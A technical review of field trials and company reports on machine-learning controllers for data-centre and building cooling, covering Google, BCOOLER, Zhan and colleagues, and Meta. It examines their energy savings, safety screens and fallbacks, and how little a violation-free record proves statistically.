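A model that predicts peak temperature is easier to check, because every five-minute step gives a measured peak to compare with the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed and the margin is two standard deviations, about 2,400 peaks a year should exceed the prediction plus the margin. A count of 5,000 would show that the margin is too small long before the hall overheats. But most of these checks come from ordinary temperatures, so the count must restart whenever the controller runs the hall warmer.

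Checks also have to continue during operation, and Wang recommends recomputing the AUROC and switching to a more directly measured signal if it falls. This is difficult because the plant never carries out the actions that the screen rejects, so the operator can see violations that the screen missed but not its false alarms. The AUROC may also fall because the screen has removed the most obvious dangers, leaving only cases that are hard to tell apart. To measure false alarms directly, the operator would have to let through a few rejected actions while staff watch the temperature and standby cooling is ready.

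## Trials on working cooling plants

The fullest published accounts of learned controllers on working cooling plants come from three research groups. None of their controllers had every part of the design:

| | Lazic and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Google server floor | campus chiller plant; mixed-use building | two rooms of a commercial data centre in China |
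| Length | 3 hours of exploration, then about a day per version | 3 months per site, on alternate days | over 2,000 hours in 2024 |
| Controls | fans and valves | setpoints and on/off choices | fans and valves |
| Compared with | a week of PID control | tuned rules, on the days between | PID control, on other dates |
| Saving | 6 to 9% of server-floor cooling cost | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | 14 to 21% of air-unit energy per unit of server energy |
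| Violations | no count | about as often as the rules, at one site | none reported |
| Temperature limits | penalised | screened | penalised |
| Learned transition model | yes | no | in training only |
| Planning several steps ahead | yes | no | no |
| Learned risk model | no | yes | no |
| Fallback controller | none described | existing rules | none described |

### A linear model on a Google server floor

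The trial by Lazic and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the only one of the three in which the controller planned ahead with a learned transition model. The model began by predicting that no reading would ever change. For three hours, every fan and valve then followed a random walk, with a new step every 30 seconds:

new setting = present setting + random step, kept between a minimum and a maximum

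The minimum and maximum control settings came from past operation, and the size of each change was also limited. For a floor with no operating history, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

The floor might overheat if every fan drifted to its minimum speed at once, even if that speed is safe for any one fan alone. Independent random walks make this unlikely, because the average of ten independent fan speeds varies only about a third as much as a single speed.

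The resulting model was linear and used the last two and a half minutes of readings. It predicted each sensor's reading from nearby equipment only, and reused the same coefficients along the floor, so it had far fewer numbers to learn. At every step, the planner then minimised

Σ q(reading − setpoint)² + Σ r(setting − minimum setting)²

where q and r are weights. The planner had to respect the ranges and step sizes for fans and valves, but it only paid a penalty for missing a temperature setpoint, whether the air was too warm or too cold. Nothing in the formula ruled out a plan that ended too hot. The operator therefore had to choose a setpoint far enough below the real limit.

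The formula also used the median reading from each small group of sensors, so a hot spot at a single sensor added nothing to the penalty.

Lazic and colleagues tested how much the exploration mattered by running the planner for about a day with each of three models. The planner scored 110 on its own cost function (lower is better) with a model trained on three hours of random exploration. It scored 118 with a model trained on a week of PID logs, even though that was 56 times as much data. It scored 140 with a model trained on three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best at the time. Conditions differed between the days, but the ranking held at every combination of water temperature and server load that they compared.

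Lazic and colleagues also compared one day of the new controller with a week of PID control. On the planner's cost scale, the cost fell from 142.2 to 116.7, which is apparently the source of the 17.9% cost reduction that Jadhav and Liu attribute to the trial. But that scale squares the fan and valve settings, so it doesn't measure money. In dollars, the saving was 6% when the new controller regulated the same temperature as the PID loops, and 9.3% when it regulated the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues note that a precise figure would need longer experiments.

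The cost comparison included only moments when temperature and pressure were close to their targets, about 74% of the data for each controller. This makes the costs more comparable, but it leaves out the moments when the floor was most likely to be too hot. The evidence for safety is that readings stayed near their targets most of the time, which is much weaker evidence than a count of violations would be.

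### A learned screen on two chiller plants

BCOOLER is the closest live test of a learned screen. It made a decision every five minutes:

1. It generated up to 100,000 actions that met all the limits on actions. Most were close to the present settings, and a few were further away.
2. For each action, ten neural networks predicted the average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited readings would reach.
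3. It discarded any action for which the average prediction plus a margin passed one of the limits. The margin was one standard deviation of the ten predictions.
4. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted power, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In the 5% of decisions reserved for exploration, disagreement earned a bonus instead.
5. It sent the action to the building's own control system, which ran further safety checks and could modify it.

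The safety margin was fairly thin. If the standard deviation captured the whole error and the errors were normally distributed, an action that only just passed the screen would still break the limit 16% of the time. Model disagreement doesn't include the plant's ordinary variation, so the real risk was probably higher. With 0.3 °C of disagreement and 0.4 °C of variation, the risk would be about 27%.

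BCOOLER's risk model was only partly separate from its energy model. The same ten networks made both kinds of prediction, although parts of each network had their own inputs. The team retrained the networks every day with the latest data.

The screen keeps readings within their limits only if the predictions are correct. As a further protection, staff at both companies could switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable.

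### Why the controllers took turns

Weather and occupancy can change a building's cooling energy far more than a better controller can. Luo and colleagues therefore alternated daily between BCOOLER and the existing rules for three months at each site. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight. They excluded the two hours after each handover from the analysis because the plant might still have been responding to the previous controller.

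They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. For example, suppose a plant uses 400 kW in mild hours and 900 kW in hot ones under the rules, but 340 and 855 kW under the learned controller. The real savings are 15% and 5%. If the rules run for 40 mild hours and 60 hot ones, and the learned controller runs for 60 mild hours and 40 hot ones, their plain averages are 700 and 546 kW, which looks like a saving of 22%. Calculating the saving within each group and then averaging the two gives 10%.

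By this method, BCOOLER saved 9% at the university campus and 13% at the mixed-use building. Trane had tuned the existing rules before the trial, which made them harder to improve on. Luo and colleagues expect that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant.

BCOOLER's savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high load, the equipment ran close to full capacity, which left the controller fewer choices. Wrong predictions are also most dangerous on those days, so one option would be to use the learned controller only in milder conditions.

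At one site, the saving grew during the trial, which ran from July to November 2021 with a pause in August. The networks may have improved with more data, but the team was also fixing software and the weather was getting cooler. Luo and colleagues didn't test versions of BCOOLER with parts removed, because each version would have needed its own long run. The trial therefore can't show how many violations the learned screen prevented.

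Running BCOOLER only on alternate days also limits the evidence on safety. Over three months, it ran for about 45 days at each site, or at most 1,000 hours after the exclusions. It never ran for more than a day at a time, so a problem that takes several days to develop could have gone unnoticed.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". The description seems fair, but the work is still the most careful comparison of the three.

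### How engineers kept correcting BCOOLER

At the site for which Luo and colleagues show results, BCOOLER broke the limits on readings about as often as the existing rule-based controller did. Some of those violations occurred because the limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the team worked with Trane to correct those limits. One limit on a water temperature depended on six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

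The team found and relaxed other bad limits when BCOOLER had no permitted actions left, or when the old rule-based controller took an action that BCOOLER would have chosen but wasn't allowed to. This is reasonable if the old controller has a good record, but each relaxed limit also lets more actions through the screen. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether a limit is a mistake or whether the old controller has been taking a risk.

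The networks also needed correcting, because they had learned from the old controller's logs to make predictions without using the actions. Errors on recorded data were still low and didn't reveal the problem, so the team designed a different test. They took a recorded moment, changed one setting, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. For example, they might change a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5 °F. They collected a few dozen such relationships, and a model's average score across them became the main criterion for deploying it.

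Choosing the inputs by hand improved the scores a lot. The team kept 50 of the 176 available readings, even though this sometimes raised the error on recorded data. The networks still couldn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by discarding the old controller's logs and training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which left about a tenth as much. This helped because BCOOLER had tried more varied actions, but the final model therefore depended on data that no plant has before a trial begins.

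BCOOLER also learned to compensate for differences between sensor readings. The limit on chilled water temperature was 45 °F, measured in the pipe that all the chillers shared. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so BCOOLER set that chiller to 47 °F, and the sensor in the pipe read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement.

It is an improvement only if the sensor in the pipe is the accurate one. If the chiller's sensor was right, the water was really at 47 °F, and the screen could not detect the violation. Maintenance could also cause trouble. If staff corrected a chiller sensor that had been reading 2 °F too high, a setpoint of 47 °F would produce water at 47 °F instead of 45 °F. Daily retraining would fix this only gradually, because most of the training data would predate the correction. Staff at a plant with a learned controller should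 therefore tell the controller's engineers before anyone recalibrates a sensor.

### Offline learning in a production data centre

Zhan and colleagues trained their controller entirely on old logs, 20 months for Room A and 15 months for Room B. The rooms hold the servers of a large Chinese video-sharing site. The transition model is a graph network with a node for each sensor and air unit, and it links only those close enough to affect each other.

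They also constrained the model with what they call time-reversal symmetry. One part of the model predicts the change from the present state to the next, and another predicts the change back. Training penalises any difference between the first change and the reverse of the second. The penalty only requires the two predictions to be consistent, so it doesn't imply that heat can flow backwards. This consistency helps to prevent overfitting when data are scarce.

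The transition model compresses states and actions into a form that makes the value of an action easier to learn. The controller doesn't use it to plan. Training then looks for a policy with high value, while penalising actions that make the model's forward and backward predictions inconsistent. It also penalises actions that differ from the logged ones, which adds an element of behaviour cloning.

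Safety appears only in the reward. For each sensor in the cold aisles, the policy loses

β ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in °C, 25 °C is the operator's limit and β is a weight. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. It begins before the air reaches the limit, but it doesn't jump there, so the policy can still exchange a warmer aisle for lower fan power. A similar penalty applies to the air leaving each unit.

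In deployment, the team added several safeguards:

- They tested candidate policies on logged data and inspected their proposed actions before giving them control.
- The data-centre operator at first allowed control of only four air units per room, then six, then all of them. PID loops ran the rest.
- Software filtered out faulty sensor data.
- Each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs.

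Averaging prevents abrupt changes, but it also delays an emergency response. If a fan is at 50% and the policy outputs 100%, the first command is 60%, and the command doesn't reach 100% until 20 minutes later. The example hall passed its limit after eight and a half minutes. A safer design would average only the commands that reduce cooling.

Zhan and colleagues describe no action screen or automatic fallback. They acknowledge that penalties in the reward may not be enough under special conditions, and propose treating limits more strictly in future work.

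### How much the air units saved

The main measure was the air units' energy as a share of the servers' energy. Under PID control, on 5 and 6 May 2024, it was about 4.4% in Room A and 6.0% in Room B. The percentages below are reductions from those levels:

| Units controlled | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–9 May, 6.5 to 7.5 hours a day | 15 to 18% | 14% |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 16% | 16% |
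| All | 11–12 November (A), 30 October to 1 November (B) | 21% | 20% |

The largest savings come from comparing one to three days in autumn with two days in spring. Server load was similar, but the temperature of the water supply or the condition of the equipment may have differed. Switching between control methods on alternating days would have removed most of these possible differences.

A longer comparison in Room B is more convincing. The learned policy ran four units for 14 days from 17 June, and PID control ran them for the next 14 days. The policy used less air-unit energy at every level of server load, and its advantage was larger at high load, the opposite of BCOOLER's pattern. The difference makes sense because the PID loops often left fan speeds almost unchanged while the load varied.

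Zhan and colleagues report a 14 to 21% energy saving in the data centre's cooling system, but they measured only the air units. In both rooms, the saving equalled about 1% of the servers' electricity use. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly further, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. Tests over two days in each room showed no clear change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the water supply. This is reassuring, but the team didn't report the chillers' energy use.

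In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the learned policy than under PID control, so the savings didn't come from running the room closer to its limit. That is better for the operator, but it makes the lack of violations less informative about how the policy would behave near the 25 °C limit.

### Riskier comparisons on 22 servers

The operator wouldn't let Zhan and colleagues try methods with weaker safety records on its servers, so they built a testbed with 22 servers and one air conditioner. They set the temperature limit at 22 °C, well below what the servers could tolerate, so a controller could exceed it without damaging anything.

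Each method controlled the air conditioner for six hours at each of three server loads. The methods used for comparison included PID control, the MPC method of Lazic and colleagues, and FISOR, an offline method that learns from the logs which states it can keep safe. Two other learned methods, CCA and CQL, reduced energy use but did badly at keeping within the temperature limit. The team's own method had no violations, and the team reports that it was the most energy-efficient at all three loads.

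The violations by CCA and CQL are evidence that low energy use alone is a poor basis for choosing a controller. They are weaker evidence against CCA, because it normally learns by interacting with a simulator but here had to learn from a fixed log.

Six-hour runs are also too short to distinguish between controllers with similar results. When the team multiplied the temperature penalty by five and then by ten, the air conditioner's energy at low load went from 29.7% of the servers' energy to 29.4% and then 31.0%. At high load, it went from 26.9% to 27.5% and then 26.1%. A stricter penalty should generally increase energy use, but neither series rises steadily, which suggests that chance can shift a result by a percentage point or so.

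None of these six runs broke the limit, so the penalty's exact weight may not matter much in ordinary conditions. But the testbed was easier to control than a full server room, and its logs covered a wider range of actions. The tests also didn't include a learned screen, the most useful comparison for the design in this reference.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Later live trials are few, and the most detailed is on a heating system. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse a three-day test at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The controller, a model-free policy trained in a simulator, ran two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store, with a rule that kept the power units on for at least three hours. The existing rules took over whenever a storage tank's temperature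 left its permitted range.

| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Factory: rules | Factory: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature below target (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

The learned controller was better on all three measures in simulation and worse on all three in the factory, although the researchers had fitted the simulator to the factory's data and its energy totals were within about 6% of the measurements over two days. The factory test lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different temperatures, but the result is still a strong reason to treat savings measured only in a digital twin, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, as predictions.

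According to the trade publication Refindustry, the Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin are testing AI that controls air, chilled-water and liquid cooling together, in a trial at an NTT Data site that runs from July 2026 to March 2027. The trial will cover both summer and winter.

Field trials on ordinary buildings are more common, but many are poorly designed. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling and judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable estimates of performance. In the remaining papers, the average cost saving in commercial buildings, weighted by test length, was 13%. BCOOLER's energy savings of 9% and 13% are similar, which makes them easier to believe.

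Only 13 of the 104 papers reported the costs of installing and maintaining the controller or discussed related difficulties. BCOOLER needed many manual fixes, which suggests that these costs can be large. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says that reported savings may not reliably predict what another operator could achieve. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

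### What 2,000 hours without a violation prove

Suppose violations occur independently at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(no violations) = e^(−rT)

To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

For 2,000 hours, r is about 0.0015 per hour, or 13 violations a year. The true rate may well be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out 13. The same calculation for other records gives:

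| Record without a violation | Hours | Highest plausible rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulated runs with all air units controlled | 79 | about 330 |
| 14-day run with four units | 336 | 78 |
| All trials by Zhan and colleagues | 2,000 | 13 |
| One full year | 8,760 | 3 |
| Three full years | 26,280 | 1 |

The 2,000 hours in the first row combine different arrangements. For part of that time, PID loops still ran most of the air units and could have compensated for a mistake by the learned policy. An operator who wants to hand over every unit therefore has much less evidence to rely on.

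In the comparison with PID control, neither controller overheated the cold aisles during its 14-day run, so this test also can't show which is safer. If the PID controller breaks a limit once a year, the new one would have to run for about three years without a violation to show at 95% confidence that it does no worse.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the hours are independent. A hall that is safe at 14:00 is very likely to be safe at 15:00, because the weather, load and equipment have hardly changed. If violations come in episodes of six hours, the limit of 13 applies to episodes, which could mean 78 hours of overheating a year. If the main risk depends on conditions that last about a fortnight, 2,000 hours contain only six independent tests. Six fortnights without a violation are still compatible with violations in 39% of fortnights, or about ten fortnights a year.

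Weather that didn't occur during a trial is a more serious problem, because the rate of violations varies with the weather. Suppose a site has 100 hours of extreme heat a year. If the trial included none of them, its results can't rule out a violation in every one. If it included ten and none had a violation, the true share of extreme-heat hours with violations could still be as high as 26%, even if the hours were independent. The runs with every air unit under learned control took place in late October and November, and BCOOLER's trials took place in the milder weather between seasons.

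Researchers could learn more from the same hours of testing by reporting how close the temperature came to the limit. If the limit is 25 °C, a trial that peaked at 23 °C is more reassuring than one that repeatedly reached 24.9 °C, though neither exceeded it. Researchers could also schedule trials for the hottest weeks, and deliberately switch off an air unit or pump while staff stand by. An hour of such testing would probably reveal more about the controller's safety than another month of ordinary operation.

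## Operators' reports of systems in routine use

A controller that ran for years at several sites could provide the long record that the trials lack. If five sites each ran for a year without a violation, that would rule out, at 95% confidence, an average rate above about 0.6 violations per site per year. Google and Meta have described learned controllers in regular use, but only in company announcements, which don't include operating hours or violation counts.

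### Google's advisory system of 2016

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, describe a system that recommended settings to staff, who decided whether to apply them. It learned from the records of thousands of sensors. One ensemble of neural networks predicted future power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the system used them to check that its recommendations would stay within operating limits.

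This check was more separate from the energy model than the one in BCOOLER, which used the same ten networks for both. But all three ensembles were trained on the same site's history, so they could all be unreliable in conditions missing from it. Staff also vetted every recommendation, so an absence of incidents wouldn't show how many bad ones the learned check had stopped.

Evans and Gao tested the system at one working data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. They report a 40% cut in cooling energy, but describe it both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent result. Their graph shows one typical day, and they don't give the temperatures, the number of test days or the spread of the results. Switching within a day also gives the plant little time to settle between periods.

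The saving for the whole building was much smaller. The 40% cut reduced the site's overhead, the energy not used for computing, by 15%. According to Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, the company's data centres had an average PUE of 1.09 in 2025. At a site with that PUE, cutting overhead by 15% would save about 1.2% of total electricity.

Later reporting has exaggerated the claim. Data Centre Magazine (2026) attributes the 40% cut to Google's global fleet and reports a 15% improvement in PUE itself. A 15% cut would take a PUE of 1.09 to 0.93, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

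According to Jadhav and Liu, Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim because it was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible. The criticism is fair, since the announcement doesn't give enough detail to repeat the test. Evans and Gao promised to publish on their method, but Jadhav and Liu still cited the announcement for the figure ten years later. Uptime Institute calls the figure the industry's best-known benchmark. It may be accurate for that site on those days, but it is at least three times the savings that BCOOLER achieved in a much more careful comparison, so other operators shouldn't expect to match it.

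### Direct control from 2018

Google's operators said that the recommendations had taught them useful habits, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but took too much effort to carry out. Gamble and Gao describe the system that followed, which sent its own actions to several data centres every five minutes. Google gave it eight safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it may miss |
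|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimate | discards actions with low confidence | confident mistakes |
| Two-layer verification | checks each action in the cloud and again on site | actions within every limit that cause trouble later |
| Constant communication | keeps the cloud and the site in contact | faults that leave the connection working |
| Continuous monitoring | watches for broken safety limits | violations hidden by a faulty sensor |
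| Automatic failover | moves the plant to a neutral state after a violation | the violation that triggers it |
| Smooth transfer | prevents sudden changes during a failover | emergencies that need a sudden change |
| Rule-based backup | runs the plant when the AI doesn't | failures of shared chillers, pumps or power |
| Human override | replaces any AI action | problems that staff notice too late |

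The uncertainty estimate is a learned safeguard. Gamble and Gao don't give the cut-off or explain how the system calculates its confidence, so outsiders can't judge how cautious it is.

The cloud check compares each action with a list of limits that the operators wrote, and the local control system then applies its own list. The second check is useful when the two lists differ. For example, if staff take a chiller out of service and tighten the local limits but nobody updates the cloud, the cloud may approve an action that needs that chiller, and the local system will reject it. The local check could also catch an instruction that a software fault corrupted in transit.

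Fixed limits can't catch every action that would later overheat the hall, so Google's system also relied on its predictions. If a prediction were wrong, the monitoring would detect the violation once it began, and the failover would follow.

Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state that a failover leads to. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules then take over.

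Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A good record in the narrow range would only be weak evidence of safety in the wider one.

### The rise from 12% to about 30%

Gamble and Gao measured savings in kilowatts of power per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. A 30% improvement would cut a plant's use from 0.60 kW per ton to 0.42 kW per ton. The system was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began, and about 30% better nine months later. Over roughly the same period, its training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

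Gamble and Gao plausibly credit the additional data, but the graph doesn't separate its effect from that of other changes. With a historical baseline, the controller also gets credit for new equipment, a different computing load or better staff habits, including habits learned from the advisory system. Power per ton accounts for the amount of cooling but not for the weather, and chillers need less power when it is cold outside. BCOOLER's alternating days avoided most of these problems.

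The averaging makes the rise harder to interpret. Each point on the graph is labelled as a trailing twelve-month figure. If the last point covers a full twelve months, it includes about three months from before direct control. If those months were 12% better than the baseline, the nine months of direct control must have averaged 36% for the twelve-month average to reach 30%. If the average instead covers only the months since launch, the early points are based on very little data. Gamble and Gao don't specify which period they used.

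The 30% and 40% figures come from different sites, with different measures and baselines, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the new system was worse.

At least one source of the savings didn't require a warmer hall. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator, said the system learned to use winter weather to make water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Colder water keeps a hall further below its upper temperature limit, but it can bring the hall closer to other limits, such as those that prevent condensation.

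Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it broke a limit, failed over or needed a human override. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of Google's data was still unpublished.

### Is it reinforcement learning, and does it still run?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* excludes Google's data-centre cooling from its confirmed cases of reinforcement learning. The survey would include it only if a public first-hand source showed that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Google's two announcements describe networks that predict the results of actions and a search for the action with the best predicted result, but neither uses the term "reinforcement learning".

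The survey does count BCOOLER, which also predicts the results of candidate actions and picks the best one, so the two categories differ little. The controller's parts matter more for judging safety than its category. The 2018 system had learned predictions of energy efficiency and temperature, and an uncertainty cut-off. Gamble and Gao don't describe a planner that looks several steps ahead, or a risk model trained separately from the energy model. Google's system is therefore evidence for learned prediction with layered checks, but not for the full design.

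Google's recent publications on efficiency don't make clear whether the system still runs. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses efficient hardware, software and buildings, but its passages on efficiency and cooling don't mention AI-run cooling. Neither does Google's current data-centre page. Google may have dropped the system, or the system may have become too ordinary to advertise. The fleet's low PUE doesn't show that the system is still in use, because building design and climate also affect PUE. Without confirmation from Google, the 2018 announcement is not evidence of eight years of safe operation.

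### Meta's airflow controller

In 2024, Meta described a learned policy with a narrower job, choosing how much air to supply to its data centres. Most of its existing data centres cool their servers with outdoor air, which fans push through filters and a misting chamber. The air has to stay between 18 and 30 °C, with a relative humidity of 13 to 80%. The building management system, the software that runs the cooling equipment, has separate control loops for temperature and humidity.

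Meta judged that a policy learned online could break service requirements or even make the hall thermally unsafe. It therefore trained the policy in a physics-based simulator, built from each building's geometry, materials and equipment:

1. Start from a state recorded at a real data centre.
2. Try a range of airflow settings in the simulator, which predicts the next state and the reward for each.
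3. Keep the settings with the best rewards, paired with the states in which they worked.
4. Train the policy on those pairs, then repeat.

The fourth step resembles behaviour cloning, except that the policy copies the best actions found in the simulator instead of the old controller's actions. The simulator can also cover weather and loads that the logs don't contain, and it lets Meta prepare a policy for a new building with no operating history.

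Meta began a pilot in one region in 2021. Over the next couple of years, the policy cut supply fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. By the cube law, a uniform cut of about 7% in airflow would save 20% of the fan energy. Meta's plant uses water only when the outdoor air is too hot or too dry, so the smaller water saving may mean the policy cut airflow less in those conditions. BCOOLER also saved less in hot weather.

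The pilot is encouraging because savings found in a simulator don't always carry over to real equipment, as the heating trial in Darmstadt showed. Meta's policy controlled only one setpoint, which probably helped. However, Meta doesn't explain how it calculated the baseline. If it compared the learned airflow with what the old rules would have set at the same moment, the reported saving could be too high. Supplying less air can leave the cold aisle warmer, and the old rules may then set a higher airflow than they would have if they had been in control all along.

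Meta also writes that temperatures "never went out of spec", but this refers to a plotted temperature profile, not the whole pilot. Meta doesn't describe an action screen, an uncertainty estimate or a fallback, so the pilot is evidence for training in a simulator but provides little evidence about learned risk models.

At the time of the announcement, Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centres and planned to use the same method in new buildings designed for AI. Results from the pilot may not apply to those buildings if their heat output changes faster or their cooling systems differ.

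### What a good record gives credit to

In all these arrangements, something other than the learned model could prevent harm. The most basic protection is an interlock, a simple device or local rule that stops a machine when conditions become dangerous. For example, an interlock shuts down a chiller if water stops flowing through it. Interlocks keep working when a neural network makes a bad prediction or the cloud connection fails. But many interlocks protect the machine rather than the servers, and shutting down a chiller leaves the hall with less cooling.

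The building's control system adds fixed limits, and staff can respond to problems that no rule covers. These protections are useful because they can fail for different reasons than the learned parts, but they are less independent if they all depend on the same sensor.

A plant's safety record reflects its learned screen and its other safeguards together. Suppose the screen at one plant lets through 10 dangerous actions a year and the screen at another lets through 100, while the other safeguards at each plant stop 99% of them. The plants would average 0.1 violations and 1 violation a year, respectively. If the violations are independent, the first plant has about a 90% chance of a year without one and the second has about a 37% chance, so a single clean year can't reliably distinguish the two screens.

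The number of actions that the later safeguards stopped would easily distinguish the two plants, at about 10 in one and 99 in the other. A control system can log these interventions automatically. To measure how much the learned screen contributes, the operator would still need to compare periods with and without it while keeping the other safeguards in place.

### Why outsiders know so little

Google's two announcements and Meta's announcement describe no incidents or near misses. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because companies write announcements to present successes, and these companies had no evident duty to report failures. A near miss in which a safeguard prevented an incident would be especially easy to leave out, although it would be among the most useful things to publish.

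Uptime Institute's (2026) annual survey of data-centre operators found that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres. Those that do are slow to share their results because they fear losing a competitive advantage. The institute expects the lack of public case studies to continue and to slow adoption. In the survey, 31% of respondents would let a well-trained AI system set values such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025. The survey gets about 600 answers each year, so the fall could be due to chance. Only 16% would let AI change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment.

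In a separate survey of equipment and service vendors, Uptime Institute (2026) found that 37% offer AI features and another 25% are developing them, with cooling optimisation among the most common uses. Three quarters of the vendors said that concerns about data quality make at least some customers hesitate. Yet in the operators' survey, more than 90% of respondents on average were very or mostly confident in their operational data. That level of confidence may be enough for monitoring but not for automatic control.

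Academic work adds little field evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 tested their methods only in simulation, while 5 tested them on physical hardware or at a production site. None counted the water the data centre withdrew, so Meta's water figure is unusual. The counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts, but a few misread abstracts wouldn't explain such a large shortage of field evidence.

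Operators could publish much more without revealing how their models work, starting with the hours under learned control and the number of violations, failovers and manual overrides. An outside engineer would also need to know how the operator chose the baseline and which safeguards were active.
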